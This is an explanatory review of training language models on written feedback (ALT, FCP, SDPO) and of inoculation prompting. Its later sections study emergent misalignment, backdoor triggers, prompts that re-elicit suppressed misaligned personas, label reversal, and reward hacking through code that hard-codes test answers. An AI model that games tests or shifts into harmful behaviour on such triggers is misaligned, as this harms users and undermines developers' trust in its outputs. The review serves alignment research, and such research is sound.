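*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALT (ALignment with Textual feedback), which keeps the feedback in the prompt, as CoH does, and trains the model in rounds. The model writes answers, a judge attaches a phrase of feedback to each, and the model trains to produce each answer when given that phrase. In the next round, the model writes new answers with the most positive phrase in its prompt.

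GPT-J wrote 96 summaries of each post. A reward model scored them, and the software labelled each fifth of the ranking, from "Excellent" to "Horrible". Because only a fifth of the summaries receive each label, asking for one label can make a summary up to five times as likely in one round, whereas labels from pairs can at most double its likelihood.

ALT also tests the effect of wording better than CoH does. An earlier method, Quark, runs the same kind of loop but marks each fifth with a new token that has no ordinary meaning. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to a PPO model's 50% of the time, and Quark's only 36% of the time. The model evidently benefits from labels in ordinary language. ALT trained on about 19,000 prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO, which Abadal Lloret and colleagues present as a large saving. But the saving is mainly in prompts rather than sampling, because ALT sampled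 96 answers per prompt and the reward model had to score about 1.8 million answers.

The feedback in these results came from a list of five phrases. When GPT-3.5 wrote free comments instead, GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to those of the starting model only 51% of the time, so the comments had taught ALT's model essentially nothing. One possible reason is that long comments rarely repeat, so the model is trained on each comment with a single answer and has to learn which comments amount to praise. GPT-3.5's comments may also have been poor.

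### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues returned to free-form comments in September 2025 with a more capable model and critic. They trained their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) first offline and then online, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had only been pretrained.

In the offline stage, the model writes eight answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems. The software discards a problem if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. From each remaining problem it takes one correct and one incorrect answer, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comments on both. For the problem "What is 17 × 6?", the pair might be 102, with the comment "Correct and concise", and 112, with "Sensible method, but the final addition is wrong". The software puts the comment $c$ in front of the problem $x$, between two special markers, and the model trains to predict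 the answer $y$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

This method is conditional SFT with a sentence or two of written feedback in place of the label. Each training sequence contains only one answer, so the model has no other answer to compare it with or copy from.

The online stage repeats a short cycle:

1. For each problem, the software draws a positive comment $c^+$ from a pool of comments that GPT-5-nano wrote in the offline stage.
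2. The model writes four answers with $c^+$ in its prompt.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh comment $c$ on each answer.
4. The model trains to predict each answer after its fresh comment $c$, using the same loss as before.

Using $c$ rather than $c^+$ in the last step keeps the labels accurate. Suppose the prompt asks for "correct and clear" and the model wrongly answers 112. If it trained on that answer after "correct and clear", it would learn to associate the phrase with mistakes. Instead, it trains on 112 after a comment that points out the error. Hindsight Experience Replay uses the same relabelling for robots, but here the new goal is a criticism.

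Drawing from a pool of real comments may also explain why FCP succeeded with free text where ALT had failed, because the requests FCP receives in use are the same kind of comments it trained on.

### Results against GRPO

Luo and colleagues compared FCP with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning widely used for mathematics and code. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward to get what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

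$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. (The original version also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is 0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25. The group average replaces PPO's value function, so there is one fewer network to train. However, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the correct steps of a solution that goes wrong in its last line. And if all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

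The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two years of AIME, a competition for American high-school students, and the average over five mathematics benchmarks that include both years.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 13.3 | 3.3 | 30.4 |
| FCP, offline stage | 7.5 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
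| FCP, both stages | 25.0 | 7.5 | 38.7 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.4 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 25.8 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

The offline stage adds 1.8 points, and the online stage adds 9.9. An ideal model would always be right when asked for a correct answer, and the offline model is far from that. Discarding the wrong answers worked better.

FCP's final lead over GRPO is too small to be meaningful. Each AIME has 30 problems, so solving one more problem raises the average by about 0.7 points, more than twice the lead. Changing the number of prompts per round moved FCP's average from 35.3% to 38.7%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, FCP again scored slightly higher than the best reward-based method, 47.8% to 47.5%. So FCP performed about as well as GRPO in these tests, which is impressive for a method that never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer.

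Two features of the comparison make it hard to say what the comments contributed. First, GRPO's rewards were scores from GPT-5-nano, so both methods had the same source of feedback. But in mathematics a developer can usually check the final answer automatically, and GRPO might have done better with rewards based on that more reliable check. Second, the ablations (runs that change one setting at a time) vary the batch size, loss, data and style of comment, but all use written comments. Running the same loop with only "correct" and "incorrect" as labels would show whether the rest of the comment helps.

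Luo and colleagues tested critique fine-tuning, which reverses the prediction by training the model to write the comment after reading the answer. With the same brief comments, average accuracy fell to 9.1%, far below the base model's. A model evidently learns more about mathematics from reading short comments than from writing them. Critique fine-tuning has worked elsewhere, however, with detailed critiques.

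### What the model does with a mixed comment

Written comments are supposed to let a model combine separate qualities, such as correctness and brevity. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the trained model followed requests about style. 74.3% of its answers contained code when the comment mentioned superfluous code, compared with 22.7% when the comment was purely positive.

But accuracy also changed. It was 68.5% after the positive comment, 61.1% after one that called the solution correct but verbose, and 53.9% after the comment about code, which also began with "Correct". If the model had treated correctness and style separately, its accuracy would have been about the same each time. It seems to have associated any complaint with weaker answers, perhaps because answers with complaints were more often wrong in its training data. Luo and colleagues interpret these results more favourably, as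 evidence that the model can learn from negative comments and still perform well when asked for good answers.

During the online stage, answers became shorter over time and the loss became unstable when the pool of positive comments included praise for brevity. The likely cause is a feedback loop in which the model writes a short answer on request, GPT-5-nano praises it as concise, and training on that answer and comment makes the next requested answer even shorter. After Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO. A reward model that favours long summaries has the opposite fault, but in both cases the developer has to notice that the judge's scores or comments reward something irrelevant and correct for it by hand.

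Lower-quality comments reduced the gain from training but did not eliminate it. GPT-5-nano wrote each comment in two styles, a professional review and a casual remark such as an ordinary user might type. Training on the casual remarks gave 32.8%, which is 2.5 points below the default run's 35.3% but 5.8 points above the base model. Such remarks would be cheap to collect from real users, but they would be less reliable than the simulated ones, because the same model wrote both comments in a single response.

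### How far FCP avoids scores

FCP's loss function contains only answers and comments. To that extent, the method fits the phrase "without scalar rewards" in the paper's title and needs no verifier, no conversion to scores and no filtering of data, as Luo and colleagues say. But the whole procedure relied on knowing which answers were correct, both to discard one-sided problems and to pick one right and one wrong answer from each of the rest. GPT-5-nano also gave each answer a numerical score along with its comments, and these scores determined which comments entered the positive pool.

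A developer could probably replace both steps by writing a dozen positive comments by hand and using every answer in the offline stage without checking it. But the reported results come from the version with scores, and the selection may well have helped, because it guaranteed that half of the offline answers were correct. The base model solved only 27% of the benchmark problems.

Keeping scores out of the loss may reduce reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answers. Luo and colleagues conclude that FCP is less prone to this than GRPO, because GPT-5-nano's scores rose less under FCP while accuracy was about the same. Their conclusion is plausible, but GRPO's higher scores did not visibly reduce its accuracy in these runs.

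### Using criticism to improve the first attempt

After a comment like "the final addition is wrong", FCP trains the model to write an answer whose final addition is wrong, whereas a person would fix the addition. Several methods from 2026 use comments to correct answers instead. They show the model feedback on its answer, observe how its predictions change, and train it to make those better predictions without the feedback.

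Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In SDPO, both are the same network with different prompts. The student sees only the problem $x$, and the teacher also sees feedback $f$.

Training starts like GRPO, with a group of answers to each problem and a check of each one. For a programming problem, the check runs the code and returns a message such as "division by zero" with the line and the input that caused it. The software then builds a prompt for the teacher. If one of the group's answers was correct, it includes that answer as a sample solution. Otherwise it includes the error message. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's original answer $y$ and gives a probability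 for every possible next token at each position, and the student trains to match these probabilities:

$$L_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The teacher's parameters $\theta'$ stay fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also shrink the gap by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

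The tides example shows what happens at one position. Suppose the student has written "The tides come mostly from the" and gives "Earth's" a probability of 60% and "Moon's" 30%. It picks "Earth's", and the feedback is that the pull comes from another body. With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher gives "Earth's" 10% and "Moon's" 80%. The logarithm of the ratio between teacher and student works as an advantage for each token:

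$$A_t(\text{Earth's}) = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx -1.8, \qquad A_t(\text{Moon's}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx +1.0$$

The teacher and student would roughly agree on "The" or "mostly", so the advantage for those words would be near zero. GRPO would instead give every word of the wrong answer the same negative advantage. It would give no signal for "Moon's", because the student never wrote that word.

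With CoH, what a model learns from comparing answers may not carry over to prompts without an earlier answer. SDPO partly solves this by directly training the model to make the improved predictions from the problem alone. The trained model also needs no label in its prompt.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The base model solved 27.9%, GRPO raised this to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%, reaching GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled answers. They also had the teacher write new answers and fine-tuned the student on the correct ones, a method close to ILF, and the student then solved 42.7%. Training the student on corrections to its own answers therefore worked better than having it imitate corrected answers, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' findings on self-correction.

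SDPO training can be unstable. When the teacher's parameters were matched to the student's after each update, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy before that was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a fixed teacher and about 50% with one that changed slowly. SDPO also depends on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt. It beat GRPO clearly with larger models and only slightly with small ones, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

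Written feedback lets a model learn from a problem it has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on nine very hard problems, one at a time, using only error messages until it succeeded. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the base model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in its context. GRPO would have had nothing to learn from until the first success. Nine problems is a small sample, but even the teacher almost never solved them at the start, so the model must have improved through many partial corrections.

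### Error messages, solutions and critiques

SDPO's feedback can be an error message, a correct solution or both. Hübotter and colleagues compared these choices on the programming problems, along with a variant that also put the student's original attempt in the teacher's prompt. "Same result" is how often the teacher, when asked to write a new answer, got the same outcome as the student's attempt.

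| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Same result | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| Model's own correct solution | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the original attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Showing the teacher the original attempt made it three times as likely to repeat that attempt's outcome and lowered the student's final accuracy by 3.8 points. This looks like the copying problem that Liu and colleagues worried about in CoH. Hübotter and colleagues avoid most of it by not showing the teacher the original attempt.

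The error message alone was the least useful form of feedback, so some of SDPO's success comes from correct solutions rather than written feedback. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that SDPO got worse on one benchmark when the model made only one attempt per problem, which left no other attempt to supply a solution. Having the model first reflect on the feedback and identify the cause of the failure reversed the decline, and the result beat ordinary SDPO with eight attempts.

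A detailed critique appears to be better than an error message or a solution. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a separate, unchanging critic comment on each step of the student's reasoning. Training with these critiques beat GRPO by 16.11 points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.27. The critiques changed the teacher's predictions only at the tokens where the reasoning failed.

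*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) suggests why a solution is less useful than a critique. Putting a correct solution in the teacher's prompt lowers the probability the teacher assigns to the student's mistake, but doesn't make the teacher favour words that would begin a correction, whereas a critique of the mistake does. The experiment used a critique of a different problem as a control, so the effect comes from the critique's content, not just its presence in the prompt.

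*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) studied models that alternate between reasoning and looking things up. With feedback in its prompt, the teacher was often stronger than the student, but the student didn't reliably catch up. The student began repeating patterns of reasoning and search that had little to do with the question, and it learned less and less from the teacher's corrections to that text.

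Comparing predictions one token at a time may be part of the problem. An early decision, such as choosing an unsuitable method, can look fine when the model makes it but cause a failure many steps later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that existing self-distillation objectives can miss these delayed effects and don't guarantee that the reward rises with each update. It proposes an objective that accounts for later consequences. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) returns to an approach closer to ILF. The model writes a complete second answer after receiving feedback, then learns to give such answers on the first attempt.

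### When the criticism is wrong

A model that learns from written criticism can also learn from bad criticism. In a survey of the field from September 2026, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, credit feedback-conditioned training with keeping the most information from each comment, but warn that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, even incorrect ones. (The survey presents ALT as a success for this approach, and its summary leaves out the failure with free comments.)

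A wrong comment harms each method differently. In FCP, it acts like a wrong label. If GPT-5-nano calls a faulty solution correct, the model becomes slightly more likely to write such solutions when asked for correct ones, though accurate comments on other answers can outweigh the mistake. In ILF, a revision that follows a wrong comment can become the answer the model imitates. In SDPO, criticism of a correct step can make the teacher lower the probability of the words in that step.

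Unjustified criticism can lead models to replace right answers with wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues' base model often did this when told only to fix any errors. Self-distillation from such revisions would teach the model to make those mistakes on its first attempt.

Hübotter and colleagues guard against this by giving the teacher the student's own answer as the correct solution whenever it passes the tests, so no criticism of a correct program reaches the teacher. But summaries and conversations, the tasks for which Liu and colleagues designed CoH, have no equivalent of these tests, and Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO would work on them. For such tasks, the critic would be a person or another model. Tayal and colleagues report that models trained specifically as critics consistently do better than a model that judges its own work, and they expect checking feedback to become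 harder than producing it.

Harmless feedback can also have unwanted effects. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that repeated self-distillation with plain praise as feedback weakened the refusals of two 14-billion-parameter models.

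## What training on bad answers leaves in the model

A model that trains on answers labelled "bad" learns to write them, and the label in its prompt then controls whether it does. In the clearest measurement, changing the comment in a feedback-conditional policy's prompt from praise to criticism cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 68.5% to 17.1%. In normal use, the developer's template supplies the "good" label. The model may still give bad answers when the label is missing, or when someone else's text has the same effect as the bad label. Most of the evidence on these two cases comes from inoculation prompting, a related method from 2025 that labels bad training data so that the model behaves better without the label.

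### The label as a switch

In the three-answer example, where A is the worst answer, an ideal model writes A 36% of the time when asked for "good" and 84% of the time when asked for "bad". The loss favours neither request, so the model learns both distributions. The developer's choice of prompt alone determines which one becomes its normal behaviour.

Luo and colleagues gave a model trained on written comments either a positive or a negative comment before it answered MATH500 problems. The positive comment described an accurate and clear answer, and the negative one described an incoherent, incomplete and disorganised answer. Compared with the base model, which solved 63.8% of the problems, accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the positive comment and 46.7 points lower with the negative one. After the negative comment, answers were more than twice as long on average and 55.6% of them contained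 code, although the comment mentioned neither length nor code. The model had evidently learned what bad answers in its data tended to look like, in addition to learning that they were wrong.

Luo and colleagues conclude that training on bad answers did not impair the model's ability to produce good ones. They seem to be right on this benchmark, where FCP scored 68.7% after its offline stage and a model fine-tuned only on correct answers scored 69.2%.

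For comparison, they gave the same comments to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Its accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.5%, which suggests that FCP's training created the switch. But the prompts differed. FCP received each comment between its special markers, as in training, while the Instruct model was told that its answer "should be expected to get" the critique, which reads more like a prediction than a request. A plain instruction to answer badly would probably have lowered the Instruct model's accuracy too.

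For CoH, the closest evidence is a run in which Liu and colleagues reversed the labels, reported in the early preprints' table of component changes.

| Training | ROUGE average | Dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CoH, normal labels | 26.90 | 78.8% |
| CoH, reversed labels | 11.27 | 18.8% |
| None (GPT-J) | 20.23 | 43.8% |

A model that had learned nothing about preferences would pick the preferred dialogue in about half the pairs. The reversed model picked it in 18.8% of pairs and the rejected dialogue in the other 81.2%, so it had learned to distinguish the two about as well as the normal model, but in the opposite direction.

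Reversing every label swaps the names of the two conditions. If the words "good" and "bad" had no earlier meaning, the reversed model asked for "good" would behave just like the normal model asked for "bad". The bottom scores are therefore a rough estimate of how an ordinary CoH model performs when a user requests a bad answer. They also show that the words' usual meaning did little to prevent the reversal, even though GPT-J must have learned from the Pile what "good" means. Someone who could swap the labels in a training file could reverse the model's behaviour without changing any answers.

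The ROUGE score is lower than this account predicts. Rejected summaries are still summaries, so a model that imitated them should hardly do worse than GPT-J with no fine-tuning. Perhaps the reversed model exaggerated the faults in its data, or the run went wrong in some other way. Liu and colleagues say only that the model can follow adversarial instructions in the chain.

### When the label is missing

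In CoH training, every labelled sequence has a feedback phrase between the prompt and the first answer, so training does not directly teach the model what to write without one. Someone who downloads the model and types only a question gets behaviour that has no examples in the preference data.

A reasonable guess is that the model averages over the labels it might have seen:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})$$

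With preference pairs, this is the distribution of answers in the data. In the example, the model would write A 60% of the time. A model trained with SFT on the preferred answers needs no label and would write A 36% of the time.

Past-token masking even trains this behaviour, because the average is the model's best prediction when the mask hides a one-word label. The final version masks 2.5% of past tokens on average, so it hides such a label about one time in forty.

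A mix of good and bad answers is tolerable for Reddit summaries, but for the HH harmlessness dialogues it would include many of the more harmful replies.

The obvious fix is to include some good answers with no label, so that the model learns to answer well by default. Luo and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, in which an empty pair of feedback markers would mean that there is no comment, and an automatic check of the answer could supply the training signal instead. If every answer with empty markers were correct, the model would learn to answer correctly by default, and feedback could still change how it answers.

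### Blocking the bad label

A model can also produce the bad label itself. In Korbak and colleagues' conditional pretraining, a marker stands before every sentence, so the model could generate a "bad" marker halfway through a text and continue in that vein. They prevented this by blocking the marker during generation. At each step the software sets its probability to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(\text{bad marker})} \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

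Banning the marker adds almost no overhead and needs no retraining. It works because the marker is a dedicated token with no other use. CoH's labels are ordinary words, so banning "bad" would also block it in an answer about bad weather. CoH leaves the feedback phrases out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to write them, but this is a weaker safeguard than a ban.

Blocking a marker in the output also doesn't stop the model from responding to it in the input. A chat service can stop users from entering a special token, for example by treating the characters they type as ordinary text. It can't do the same for CoH, because "a bad answer is:", "a worse reply:" and any number of paraphrases may all prompt bad answers. The varied templates that help a CoH model generalize to new positive phrases presumably help it generalize to new negative ones too.

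With an open model, the user controls both the prompt and the generation software, so they can bypass both precautions. Such a user could also remove a normal model's safety training by fine-tuning it, but they wouldn't need to if they had a model that already gives harmful replies after a certain label.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses the switch to reduce an unwanted trait. Before fine-tuning on data with the trait, the developer adds an instruction that asks for it. Users then get the model without that instruction, and the trait appears much less often than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. Two groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

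In their first test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and showed them even on unrelated questions. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

Another of their experiments is closer to training on good and bad answers. Half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and with no added instruction the fine-tuned model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French. If the Spanish answers are treated as bad and the French ones as good, this is conditional SFT with a label on only the bad answers.

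A more serious use is against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions, for instance by expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this wider misbehaviour for three datasets by putting the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. However, the instruction described malice and did not mention insecure code, and the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed.

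Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model can also keep learning something useful from the flawed data. In one of their four settings, they fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer cheats than after ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the four instructions they tried left the model better than before training, presumably because it had learned from the cheating solutions to follow the format and write valid Python.

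This is probably because the instruction makes the bad answer more likely. For a token with probability $p$, the loss pushes with a strength of $1 - p$ to raise the score from which the model computes that probability. Suppose a word in a bad answer has a probability of 5% after the plain question and 80% when the prompt asks for a bad answer. The instruction reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.20, so training changes the parameters less, and less carries over to other prompts.

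Several results fit this account. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction has to describe the behaviour, and that a similar-looking one that leaves it out has no effect. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the behaviour before training and how well the same instruction later suppressed it. The two measures correlated at 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. The test failed in a fifth case because Qwen-2-7B had not yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the candidates made it cheat.

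The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. On a task about flattery, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than the same instruction with the verb "respond". Preliminary runs also suggested that its effect can fade with longer training.

Inoculation prompting can also make misuse easier. It made two of six models more likely to show the bad behaviour on request. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B trained on the cheating solutions, also became more willing to carry out harmful instructions unrelated to code. In other models, compliance stayed about the same or fell slightly.

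### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Suppressing a behaviour when the training prompt is absent does not remove it from the model. Tan and colleagues noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code with the "malicious" instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Those prompts did not cause misalignment in GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning or in a version trained on secure code.

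In their most striking case, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 asked for an unusual answer format, and the tests used that format too. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the persona in nine of them. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful advice with the "malicious" instruction and averaged the results over five datasets.

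| Behaviour of the inoculated models | No system prompt | Training instruction restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 claims to be Hitler | Almost never | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (Hitler data) gives misaligned answers | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B gives misaligned answers | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The first row is the most worrying because the instruction made the switch stronger than the original problem. Restoring the exact instruction is a partly unfair test, at least for Qwen, since a model told to be malicious may misbehave without any bad training. But the Hitler persona also came back after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The results varied a lot between training runs. With the "be funny" prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different training instruction, about answering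 personal questions as a famous person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

Similarity of wording only partly explains which prompts work. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activations just before it began to answer with its activations on the training examples. For misaligned answers, the rank correlation between this similarity and the strength of a prompt's effect was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter one. For a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the unwanted habit was writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 for activations and slightly negative for similarity in meaning. A developer could use activation similarity to choose which prompts to test, although these correlations don't establish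 that the activations cause the behaviour.

Training on the model's own answers reduces the leakage. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set with the same instruction. When they put the instruction back in the prompt, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on Qwen's answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own. When GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers, harmless and opposite variants of the instruction produced no misalignment. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B. Leakage grew as the training answers became less probable under the model, which supports the explanation based on surprise.

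Using an invented token as the label avoids the everyday meanings of ordinary words, but a new token means nothing to the model, so it can't make a bad answer less surprising. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) first gave a token meaning by training a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, and its misalignment on other tests fell from 0.41 to 0.17.

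The token has the same advantage as Korbak's marker, since a developer can stop the model from generating it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning data raised misalignment again even without the token. The method also didn't work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better.

### From inoculation to good and bad pairs

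CoH and conditional SFT have an advantage over most of these experiments because their data includes good answers. When every training example has the unwanted trait and the same instruction, no example shows the model how to behave otherwise. When good and bad answers have different labels, the model trains on both, and even a meaningless label helps because it predicts which kind of answer follows.

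To demonstrate an attack, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a nonsense string in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The resulting model was misaligned only when the string was present. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a *backdoor*. A preference dataset with "Bad:" before the worse answers has the same structure, except that the developer chose the trigger.

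That separation helps default behaviour, but it held for a nonsense string that nobody types by accident, whereas CoH and FCP use ordinary language. A user who complains that the last reply was "unclear and disorganised" writes almost the same words as the comment that cut FCP's accuracy to 17.1%. FCP's special markers may keep such a complaint from acting as a label, and so may the position of the phrase in CoH, directly before an answer. A developer should test these protections before relying on them, because some of the prompts in the inoculation experiments were only loosely related.

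CoH's data also come mostly from other models, and Dubiński and colleagues generally saw more leakage with such data. FCP should be safer in this respect because it trains a model on its own answers.

How much a leak matters depends on what the bad answers contain. The inoculation studies used harmful advice and sabotaged code, whereas a rejected Reddit summary is usually just a poorer summary. A CoH model that slips into its "bad" mode when summarizing wastes the reader's time. A slip is more serious if the model was trained on the HH data, which includes harmful replies.

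Mixing unlabelled bad answers with good ones is also unsafe. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, because it had learned to use the format as a label for the bad answers.

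Two changes to CoH would address the problem more directly. A developer could label only the bad answers, as in the Spanish and French experiment, so that an ordinary prompt would match the good examples. Or the loss could cover only the better answer in each sequence, as in the February 2023 version of the method, so that the model would never be trained to write a bad one. The model would then have no separate distribution of bad answers to compare with the good ones when ranking samples, but CoH doesn't make that comparison anyway.
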